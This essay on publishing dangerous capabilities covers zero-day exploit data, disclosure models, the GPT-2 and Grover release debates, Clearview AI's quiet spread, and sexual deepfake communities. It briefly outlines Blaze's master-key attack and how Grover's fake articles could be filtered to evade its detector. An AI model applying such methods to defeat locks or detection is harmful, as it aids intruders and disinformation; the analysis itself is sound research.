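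Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* reports 18 flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. The study calls these durations lower bounds because the first download in the records may not have been the first attack. Its method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed, including some that attackers used through websites or hid in documents.

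Attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws each reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, and four of those flaws were each used against only one machine. The median was 14 machines. Bilge and Dumitras concluded that attackers mostly save zero-days for chosen targets. But the Conficker worm used one of the flaws to infect about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection.

The prices of zero-days are further evidence that an attack is worth more while the flaw it uses is unknown. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices from $5,000 to $250,000, and some buyers pay in instalments, only for as long as the flaw stays unpatched. Attackers also seem to hurry when a flaw is about to become public. The file used in a 2011 break-in at the security company RSA went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited was disclosed.

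### How disclosure changes attacks and patches

After 18 software flaws became public, attacks on them increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Attackers were still using most of them years later.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers measured attacks before disclosure by counting downloads of particular malicious files, but measured later attacks by counting antivirus detections, which can also include disguised versions of those files. This change in method probably exaggerates the rise. Disclosure may also not have caused all of it, because an attack that is already spreading quickly is more likely to be noticed and published. Many of the later attacks must have failed, since antivirus software caught them.

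Even so, the upper figure suggests that disclosure can increase the number of victims. Under the earlier model of harm, if attacks increase 100,000-fold, disclosure reduces the number of victims only if more than 99.999% of the attempts that would once have worked now fail. No patch reaches that many people quickly. However, the victims differ, and a spy who spends ten months inside a defence company may do more damage than a criminal who infects thousands of home computers.

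Arora and colleagues measured a smaller effect with honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody uses for real work, so almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. They counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws in traffic records from 14 honeypots run by the Honeynet Project and its affiliates, covering nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were secret, some were public without a patch, and the rest had patches. Comparing changes over time, they estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. Publishing a flaw and its patch together added an estimated 0.25, but the margin of error includes zero.

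These numbers are uncertain. Another analysis of the same data estimated the effect of publication at only 0.11 attacks a day and found that patches were associated with more attacks, not fewer. Attackers tried to use only 44 of the 328 flaws. Honeypots also miss targeted attacks, which are the main use of secret flaws.

The study's figures on timing suggest that patches help attackers. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, compared with 16 days when a patch was released with the disclosure. A patch shows attackers which code was wrong, and people who have not installed the patch are still vulnerable.

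Disclosure also leads vendors to fix vulnerabilities sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is good evidence for the old claim that publicity puts pressure on companies.

How people disclose a flaw also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after disclosure to a limited circle. According to a Temple University course summary of the study, full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks. Attackers started earlier and were more active for a while, but stopped sooner.

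Publishing attack code before there is a patch looks like the worst option. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, early attack code gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently. The code both alerts criminals to a flaw and lets them exploit it, before companies have a patch to install.

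### How quickly attackers move now

Attackers often start before the public knows anything. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found evidence of first exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, reports that attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.4%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The same report breaks down the 495 newly exploited flaws by the time between publication and the first known attack:

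| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck's median delay, counted from publication, was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning a week before the patch came out. The two figures are compatible because VulnCheck's is a median and Mandiant's is an average, which a few flaws exploited secretly long before their patches can pull below zero.

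Defenders are slower than attackers. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the data breaches that Verizon studied, and that the median time to patch had risen above the previous year's 32 days. In VulnCheck's figures, attackers had begun using 39% of the exploited flaws within 31 days of publication.

However, attackers ignore most published flaws. The 495 exploited flaws counted in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the number published in that period, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), which also warns of a "growing patch gap" as AI tools find more flaws for software makers to fix. Attackers already have thousands of flaws to choose from, so learning about a new one helps them less than it would if flaws were rare.

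These findings can support either secrecy or disclosure, as an invented example shows. Suppose one group uses a secret flaw to break into 10 companies a month, and would go unnoticed for another two years. If nobody discloses the flaw, the group breaks into 240 companies. If a researcher publishes it before there is a patch, other attackers might hit 1,000 companies in the first month, with the number halving each month after that, for a total of about 2,000. But if the maker first sends out an automatic patch that protects 95% of users, the total falls to about 100. Coordinated disclosure aims for this result, and it depends on having a patch that most people install.

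### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Programmers tend to favour disclosure, while soldiers tend to favour secrecy. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, presented this puzzle to the Full Disclosure mailing list as a conflict between the clichés "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships".

Swire, a law professor, thought both views could be right in different settings. His model compares how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

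| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy is pointless | Open-source software: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets: keep quiet | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

An army gains nothing by publishing a map of its land mines, since outsiders are unlikely to improve the minefield and the enemy would walk around it. Publishing a program's code can help its defenders more, because outside programmers find and correct mistakes. AI developers could also share information with selected groups first. One could tell banks and the police about a new kind of fraud before telling the public, but victims would remain unaware in the meantime.

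How long a secret stays useful depends partly on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and whether they share it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls Swire's model semi-mathematical because it ranks such factors only as high or low. A soldier who finds a mine by stepping on it cannot try again, but a hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times at home and then tell everyone else what worked. Hiding a flaw in popular software therefore gives weak protection.

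With capability obscurity, the attackers have the secret and the victims need to learn. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, objected to Swire that digital and physical security were fundamentally different. A person would notice a stolen chair but might not notice a hacked computer. This difference fits Swire's model as a case where learning is low. Victims who don't notice an attack learn nothing from it and cannot warn anyone, which helps explain how zero-day attacks can last 312 days.

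Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that the debate wrongly assumed disclosure covers every detail, when supporters of disclosure do not recommend that. Project Zero's first-week notices are an extreme case of the partial disclosure he had in mind.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2020, after both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed disclosure rules from software security, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether AI researchers should copy them. Their framework starts with counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge even if the researcher didn't publish it. Attackers may discover it independently, hear it from other attackers, or read it when another researcher publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this third possibility when deciding whether to publish, because otherwise everyone could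 publish on the grounds that somebody else soon would. They suggest that researchers choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

Counterfactual possession also applies to defenders. If engineers at a large platform such as Facebook would have found a weakness anyway, publishing it adds little to their defences. This seems less relevant to telephone fraud, because the people who answer the phone have no engineers to find weaknesses for them.

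Attackers must also have the capacity to apply what they learn. Who falls in the "Goldilocks zone", able to use a discovery but not to make it, depends on what a researcher publishes:

- A scientific insight mostly helps highly skilled groups that had not quite reached it themselves.
- Code helps less skilled attackers, since an expert could often rebuild it from the paper.
- A trained model's weights help people who cannot afford the computing needed to train one.

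In these terms, Project Zero claims that hardly anyone is in the zone for its reports. Ready-made attack code puts many more people in it, including "script kiddies", who can run an attack without understanding it.

The other half of the framework is whether defenders have a fix and can spread it without too much effort or expense. Software does well on both counts because makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Publication is more dangerous where no such fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

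### Blaze's master-key flaw

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in the mechanical locks used in many offices, hotels and apartment buildings. Each door opens with its own key and with a master key that opens every door in the building. Blaze showed that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the shape of the master key.

The weakness arises because each pin in the lock accepts two heights, one for the ordinary key and one for the master. An attacker can therefore test one pin at a time while leaving the others at heights that already work. With six pins and seven possible heights, this takes at most 36 tests, compared with up to 117,649 for guessing all the pins together.

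Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Building managers would have had to replace their locks one at a time, rather than download a fix, and lose the convenience of a single key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the dispute as a culture clash, since Blaze had applied the norms of computer security to a trade with different norms.

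The locksmiths' complaint was reasonable, because the attack needs few tools and little skill. But the warning had some value even without a cheap fix. A manager who knew about the flaw could take the most sensitive rooms off the master key, and a tenant could decide not to keep valuables behind such a lock. Some people in the trade had also known about the attack for years, so keeping it quiet had protected customers less than they supposed.

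### Why the software lesson transfers poorly to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe think that many kinds of AI misuse resemble the master-key problem more than the software one. AI systems can imitate human activities such as speaking and writing, so they can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals exploited this habit in a 2019 fraud the paper mentions. The habit is useful and nearly universal, and no company can issue an update that removes it.

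| | Software flaw | Master-key flaw | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there a complete fix?** | Usually | Yes, by giving up master keys | No, but people can check in another way |
| **How does protection spread?** | Often by automatic update | Lock by lock | Person by person |
| **Must the victim know about the threat?** | Often not | The building manager must | Usually |

Shevlane and Dafoe, like Zelikman, doubt that a general warning to society solves this, and they add that such a warning can also make people distrust true information. They doubt that automatic detection can replace the warning, either. A phone company trying to catch cloned voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, pay for a lot of computing, and interrupt some genuine conversations by mistake.

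They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and that this will happen more often than it does in computer security. They are probably right about code and models, which give attackers something to use. The argument is weaker against announcing that a capability exists. A phone can install a patch automatically, so its owner never needs to hear about the flaw. Someone who gets a call in a cloned voice has no such protection and must know about the trick and remember it at the time. Publicity will therefore usually protect people less well than a patch would, but silence may also harm them more, because their defence depends mostly on knowing about the trick.

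### The case for releasing a model as a defence

Some AI researchers rejected this caution and released their text generators to help defenders. The best-known example is Grover, which a University of Washington team built in 2019 specifically to write fake news. Like advocates of software disclosure, the team argued that malicious groups could easily build such a model, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that obscurity would not protect anyone.

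The text generator Grover was also the best tool its team tested for detecting its own articles. It told them from human writing about 92% of the time, compared with about 73% for the best of the other detectors, so a defender without a strong generator would have had a weaker detector. But the team found that an attacker could run Grover's articles through the detector and keep only those that passed, which were harder to catch unless the detector had trained on many similar ones. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to give the detector to everyone.

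Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one in full, he accepted that there were dangers but still favoured release, saying that researchers needed access to guard against them. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a vulnerability, while OpenAI was taking much longer. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because a software maker can use that month to write a patch, but no patch could protect people who read the model's output.

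Defenders can study a model without the public having it. The Grover team published its code and dataset at once, but for several months researchers, including those working on detection, had to email for the largest versions of the model. Anyone could still read what Grover did during that time. A well-funded attacker could also use the code to train a copy, so the restriction mainly stopped people who lacked the money or skill to do that. The team later released the largest versions to everyone.

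## Clearview AI before 2020: face recognition sold without public notice

Grover's developers limited who could run their largest model but publicly described what it did. Clearview AI, a New York start-up founded in 2017, shared a tool for identifying strangers from photographs widely but without public notice. By February 2020, thousands of police officers, company employees and rich acquaintances of the firm had tried it, and hardly anyone else had known it existed until that January. This was close to a pure quiet release, though Clearview was not very strict about who got access.

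### How the search worked

Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated Clearview's system. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), a program searched public web pages for pictures of faces and saved each picture with its link. A neural network then converted each face into a list of 512 numbers. When a user uploaded a photograph, the software compared its numbers with those of more than 3 billion stored pictures and displayed the likely matches. Clearview said it kept no names or addresses, but clicking on a match opened the original page, which might be the person's own Facebook profile.

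American police had experimented with face recognition for years, often searching pictures they already held. Chicago's other system, for example, searched only local mugshots. With Clearview, an officer or anyone else with a login could identify somebody who had no police record.

### Who had it and how it stayed out of view

Some of the earliest users were potential investors. Boing Boing (2020), drawing on a New York Times article, describes investors and clients using the app on dates and at parties. The billionaire John Catsimatidis used it in a restaurant to look up a man his daughter was having dinner with. He also used it to catch people stealing Häagen-Dazs from his grocery shops.

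Clearview also sought police customers. Emails in SPLC's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022) show co-founder Richard Schwartz arranging a meeting with a New York police inspector in October 2018. The department ran a trial from December 2018 to March 2019. At other departments, Clearview often bypassed police chiefs and purchasing staff. It offered free trials to almost anyone with a police or government email address, told them to "run wild", and encouraged them to test the software on friends and family. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the company's usage data, reported in 2021 that more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 American public bodies had used the software.

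Private companies also had access to Clearview's face recognition. In February 2020, Clearview confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its client list. That month, BuzzFeed News reported from internal documents that people at 2,228 organisations in 27 countries had run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 companies had accounts, including the department store chain Macy's, which had run over 6,000 searches. Shortly before these reports, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had said on television that the product was "strictly for law enforcement".

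| Organisation | Searches by early 2020 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New York police | Over 11,000 | Denied having any formal relationship with Clearview |
| Bank of America | Over 1,900 | Said it had never been a client |
| Alameda police, California | Nearly 550 | City officials had not known, and some searches came after a ban |
| Los Angeles police | Nearly 475 | Said the use was "not authorized" |
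| Home Depot | Nearly 100 | "We don't use Clearview AI" |

Some denials were probably sincere. At 69 public bodies, officials told BuzzFeed News that no employee had used Clearview, then checked and found that at least one had. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, said, "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it."

Clearview also hid from outsiders. It published false details about its address and staff, and erased its founders' social media. According to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill received a tip about the company in November 2019. Hill asked police officers to run her photograph through the app. HuffPost reports that Clearview representatives then phoned the officers and asked whether they were talking to a journalist. Her article appeared on 18 January 2020.

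Nobody has counted the harm done while Clearview was hidden from the public. The leaked data records half a million searches, but not what people did with the results. Some searches were trade-show demonstrations or officers looking up colleagues, and many were official police work, including child abuse investigations, so the total is not a count of misuses. The searches for party guests and the daughter's dinner companion are better examples of misuse, but only a few such stories have become public.

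### What difference knowing would have made

The Canadian regulators found that people who posted pictures had no reason to expect them to be used this way. Clearview said that it skipped pictures behind privacy settings and obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should not visit. If that is true, someone who had heard of Clearview in 2017 could have made their account private before the company collected their pictures.

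The same warning was much less useful after 2020. Clearview stores pictures indefinitely, so hiding a photograph later does not remove Clearview's copy, and friends and employers post pictures as well. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed out that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but can't change their face. In the earlier model, e was fairly high before Clearview copied a person's pictures and close to zero afterwards.

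Websites were better able to object, and they did so quickly once they knew. Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo sent letters on 5 and 6 February 2020 demanding that Clearview stop collecting images from their sites. Letters sent in 2018 would probably not have achieved much more. Clearview claimed a constitutional right to use public pictures, and by 2025 its database held more than 60 billion images, according to National Law Review.

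In December 2019, a month before Hill's article, Alameda became the fourth Californian city to ban face recognition. Its council did not know that the city's police officers had free Clearview accounts, and some officers kept using them until at least February 2020. Utah's legislators knew how the product had spread when they acted in 2021. Their bill requires officers to submit a written request before a search and forbids state agencies to accept free trials, which few people would have thought to ban without the exposure of Clearview.

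Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the product. Clearview advertised accuracy of up to 100%, but it did not submit its algorithm to an independent test until October 2021. The algorithm ranked among the top ten of about 300 at deciding whether two pictures showed the same person. In November, the New York Times reported that it had also placed among the top ten of nearly 100 vendors at the harder task of finding one face among many. These results support part of the company's claim, but by then police had been using the software for about three years.

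### Suspects who never learned how police found them

In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Florida whether to name Clearview in reports or "keep it vague". The colleague replied that "investigative techniques" would do.

After Clearview became publicly known, police still routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used face recognition. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found this in more than 1,000 investigations in which police in 15 states had used the technology, from Clearview or other suppliers. In Miami, searches over four years contributed to at least 186 arrests, and police told only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested. The true share may be higher because the newspaper could not reach everybody. Miami police also said that they had sometimes used the software only to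 find a suspect's social media.

Quran Reid spent six days in jail in 2022, accused of buying luxury purses with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The detective's affidavit cited "a credible source", which was a face recognition match. The case ended after his lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole and the thief did not. A defendant who knows about a match can ask how many other faces the software returned and how often it is wrong. Francisco Arteaga asked for this information in New Jersey, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to it. The New York police, who had run the search, still refused to hand it over. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga, who had spent four years in jail awaiting trial, pleaded guilty while maintaining his innocence.

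By then anybody could read about face recognition in a newspaper, but these defendants needed to know that police had used it on *them*, which they could not learn from general publicity. A disclosure rule can give defendants that information. Colorado passed one in 2022, and police in Arvada gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since.

Undisclosed use also hides mistakes, because people who don't know about a match cannot report that it was wrong. BuzzFeed News had found no wrongful arrest linked to Clearview by 2021, and Ton-That cited the absence of reported cases as evidence that the software was unbiased. The Post knew of seven wrongful arrests involving any company's face recognition software by October 2024, and EPIC, an American privacy group, has counted fourteen. In March 2026 news outlets reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had relied on a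 Clearview match to arrest a Tennessee woman for bank fraud. She had never been to North Dakota, and there was evidence that she had been shopping in Tennessee at the time.

### The case for discretion

Police forces gave several reasons for their silence. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, tell officers not to document the lead, because state law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure, but say they would reveal the source if asked in a criminal proceeding. A spokeswoman for Pflugerville, Texas, said that detectives use many tools and do not list each one. Other forces said they treat a match as a tip and never arrest on it alone. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* weakens that last defence, reporting that a later Post investigation found police regularly arresting people on a match alone.

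The Springfield officer had a simpler motive, to keep the method from suspects. This makes sense while a case is open, since a fugitive who knows about face searches may stay out of photographs, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the tool's existence. Suspects can't easily change their faces or withdraw old pictures, and police have continued to report successes since 2020. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026), a company press release, describes an operation that located 34 missing children and teenagers. This is weak evidence about criminals, since missing children may not be trying to defeat a face search, but it shows that publicity did not make the tool useless.

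Clearview told the Canadian regulators that any harm was hypothetical and no worse than that of a Google search for someone's name. This comparison omits the main difference, which is that a stranger on a train needs a person's name to search for them on Google but only a photograph to search for them on Clearview.

### What exposure changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Hill's article appears, and New Jersey bars its police from using Clearview |
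| February 2020 | Websites object, Canadian regulators open investigations, and Apple removes the app |
| May 2020 | The ACLU sues under an Illinois law on biometric data |
| July 2020 | Clearview leaves Canada |
| November 2020 | Los Angeles police ban commercial face recognition |
| May 2022 | Clearview settles with the ACLU, and Britain's privacy regulator fines it more than £7.5 million |
| September 2024 | The Dutch regulator fines it €30.5 million |
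| July 2026 | An American appeals court cancels a separate class settlement |

Private parties lost the most access. According to the Seventh Circuit (2026), the ACLU settlement lets Illinois residents opt out and permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties its database unless the company complies with the Illinois law.

People in Clearview's database have struggled to get compensation. Their class action ended in a deal for 23% of the company's value because it was too poor to pay a large sum. Wainer, in *Take It at Face Value*, noted the oddity that Clearview's success depends on the harms its victims sued over. The appeals court found a procedural fault and sent the case back, so it was still open after six years. The British fine is also unsettled. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power over Clearview, a higher tribunal largely reversed that in October 2025,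 and the Court of Appeal heard the company's challenge a year later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Clearview argues that it doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

American police use of Clearview clearly grew, although the counts come from different sources. Public bodies ran about 340,000 searches between 2018 and February 2020. American police ran more than a million in 2022 and about twice as many in 2023. Ton-That claimed 3,100 police agencies as users by March 2021, compared with the 1,803 public bodies in BuzzFeed's data a year earlier. Publicity may have helped advertise Clearview, but the company was already emailing police across the country and would probably have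 grown anyway. Use also became somewhat more orderly. After March 2020, trial users needed a superior's approval, and by 2021 Clearview told officers on its website to enter a case number before searching.

The public's recognition lag was 13 months, counted from the start of the New York police trial. It may have been closer to two years, because some searches took place earlier in 2018. Websites and regulators responded within weeks of the article. Recognition of individual uses took far longer. Miami's chief public defender, for example, learned which clients police had identified with Clearview only when the Post showed him a list in 2024.

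Clearview is now publicly known. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with the company in September 2025 worth up to $9.2 million. A year later, journalists described a prototype that Clearview was still testing. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, writes that it could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates. But particular uses can still begin quietly. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had Clearview running months before it published a notice seeking six accounts.

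## Sexual deepfakes since 2017: what publicity did for abusers and for victims

Sexual deepfakes, in which software puts a real person's face or body into a sexual picture or video, were secret for hardly any time, whereas Clearview's face search stayed out of public view for at least a year. Deepfake makers posted their work on public websites, and a journalist described it within weeks. If publicity makes deceptive technology less harmful, as Zhang argued about GPT-2, the women in these videos should have been among the first to benefit.

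### From one Reddit forum to a ban

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Anderson, of Stanford University, dates the forum devoted to such videos to 2 November. On 11 December the journalist Samantha Cole told a wider public about them in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (2017), published by Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site.

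The November date may be too early. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), fans created the forum in the weeks after Motherboard found the user. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) analyses archived posts that begin on 14 December. If the forum did open later, newspaper readers could have known about the videos before it existed.

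In mid-January 2018 members of the forum released an easy-to-use application. People with no programming experience could run it, according to Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018). Twitter, Discord, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat soon banned the videos. On 7 February Reddit closed the forum, which by then had nearly 90,000 subscribers.

| Date | Event | Time since 2 November 2017 |
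|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2017 | Motherboard publishes its report | 39 days |
| Mid-January 2018 | Forum members release the application | About 2½ months |
| 7 February 2018 | Reddit bans the forum | 97 days |
| 15 February 2018 | A successor site is running | 105 days |
| 19 May 2025 | The TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes US law | 7 years 6 months |
| 19 May 2026 | The Act's duties for platforms take effect | 8 years 6 months |

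Most subscribers probably looked without posting. Timmerman and colleagues recovered posts from about 1,500 accounts, fewer than 2% of the subscribers, although their archive is missing the final weeks of comments.

The attention also had one good result. For years, Reddit had tolerated forums where people shared photographs edited to put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. After the AI version made the news, Reddit's new rule closed those older forums too.

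### The claim that more fakes would protect people

The user "deepfakes" told Vice that any technology can do harm and that he saw nothing wrong with more members of the public taking up machine learning. Programmers who built on his code later made a stronger argument, close to Zhang's. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of one such project, which refused to help anyone make pornography. Some thought that the more deepfakes people saw, the less they would trust any video, so fake news and defamatory pornography would lose their power. One project leader called this "inoculation". On this view, keeping deepfakes "locked away would do more harm than good".

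Access to deepfake tools spread, and people probably became more sceptical of video, but the abuse did not fade. In May 2025, 31 websites offering tools for sexual fakes had a combined 20.7 million visits, according to *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism.

The inoculation argument suits deepfakes that work by fooling people, such as a fake speech by a president. But in a 2019 count that Widder and colleagues cite, 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, and a man who visits a deepfake forum to watch it already knows that it is fake.

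### Publicity as recruitment

The early history looks like a case of attention hazard, in which news of a method attracts people who want to use it. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that the trend gained momentum shortly after Motherboard's article. The forum's busiest month was January 2018.

But the easy-to-use application came out that same month, and either event could explain the growth. In Vice's account, some of the causation ran the other way, since more outlets covered the videos as they became easier to make. The most likely abusers also may not have needed press coverage to learn about the videos, because "Deepfakes" had first posted his on a forum for people who already enjoyed faked pictures of celebrities.

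A better-documented case is DeepNude, an app released in June 2019 that made fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs. Its creator withdrew it the day after an article about it appeared. Puglielli and Craanen found that mentions of "deepnude requests" then rose rapidly on a 4chan board where people ask for sexual material, peaking at 4,705 in the week after the article. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) bases on this count its broader statement that activity on technical forums jumps after media coverage of such tools.

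One peak after one article is weak evidence for a general rule. The app was withdrawn so soon after the article that some of the posts may have come from people who already knew about it and were looking for a copy. Puglielli and Craanen give a second example, from August 2021, when the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on another app and Google searches for it and similar products rose. Searches and mentions are also imperfect signs of abuse. For example, mentions on Tumblr jumped in early 2023 because of a post that criticised the tools after a woman described what had happened to her.

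By then the sellers were doing most of the publicity themselves, and teenagers would have seen their advertisements even if journalists had stopped writing about the subject. Puglielli and Craanen counted 410,592 mentions of the 31 tools across social media and other sites between June 2020 and July 2025. About 70% were on X, where the largest peaks looked like automated advertising. In one month there were 29,126 such mentions, for about four tools. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025.

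Indicator's traffic figures suggest that news coverage now has a smaller effect on total traffic. One of the services reporters mention most had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Combined traffic to ten leading services grew by only 4% in six months. If the coverage helped that service at all, the service may mostly have taken customers from its competitors.

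A warning can also leave out the name of the product. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies three websites that host such images but names only 4chan, because naming the other two could send them visitors and improve their search rankings. Parents and head teachers need to know that a pupil can turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, but not which app does it. The name is more useful to abusers, and DeepNude's name stayed useful to sellers long after the app had gone. Puglielli and Craanen found a later tool that advertised itself with the words "remember Deepnude?"

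### How newcomers learn to make the images

People who hear that sexual deepfakes exist still need the skill to make them. Medeiros and colleagues studied how people acquire that skill, using 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. They labelled several hundred posts by hand and used software to classify the rest of the 4chan material.

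Asking other people for an image seldom worked. The researchers counted 17,702 such requests on 4chan, of which only 62 got a response, or about one in 285. Their software probably missed some responses, but a newcomer who had only the idea would usually not have got a picture by asking. He had to learn to make one or pay for an app.

On 4chan, some users taught newcomers, answered their questions and pointed them to guides. Teaching made up only 1.3% of posts. Of the 172 named users who posted generated images, 71 had first appeared in some other role, usually as general chat participants. Forty of those 71 (56.3%) had interacted with a teacher before posting their first image.

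This is reasonable evidence that teachers matter, but it doesn't show that they caused 56.3% of the transitions. More than 95% of posts on the thread were anonymous, so the 71 people are a small and perhaps unusual group. We also don't know what share of the people who chatted but never made images had met a teacher, which would be the most useful comparison. If about half had, the contact may only reflect how much time people spent on the thread.

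Many Reddit users had an incentive to recruit others to commercial apps. Of the 3,683 posts and comments in the study that mentioned these apps, two-thirds contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when somebody followed it. Only one mentioned consent. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the teachers and the apps help people move from awareness to deployment. Publicity probably recruited more abusers in 2018, when few people knew of the idea, than it does now.

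### The access ratchet

Access to these tools has been very hard to take back, which fits the "access ratchet" that Ovadya and Whittlestone warned about. *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web* (Farokhmanesh, 2018) quotes a Reddit user who defended deepfakes by saying that "since the technology can't be uninvented, we have to advance with it". The claim that the technology can't be uninvented has held up well, but it doesn't follow that we have to advance with it.

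The successor site was running eight days after Reddit's ban. It developed a paid market, and paying customers make sexual deepfakes harder to stop. According to Timmerman and colleagues, 98.5% of the demand in that market was for non-consensual pornography. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined 830 threads from customers there. Among the 58 posts that gave a price, a video cost $87.50 on average, though some people offered or accepted as little as $1.

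A platform can delete the deepfake tools it hosts, but not the copies users have already downloaded. ASIS International's *Researchers*, a news item about a University of Oxford study, reports that one platform offered nearly 35,000 tools for making images of particular people, and that users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since 2022. In 96% of cases the target was an identifiable woman.

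The successor site closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the two events as a natural experiment. For each of the three websites they studied, they predicted activity in the sections for hosting or requesting sexual fakes, based on other pornographic sections that had followed a similar trend before the two events. They then compared the prediction with actual activity over the next 23 weeks.

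| Website and section | Average weekly change in posts, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 more |
| Website B, fakes | No significant change |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more |

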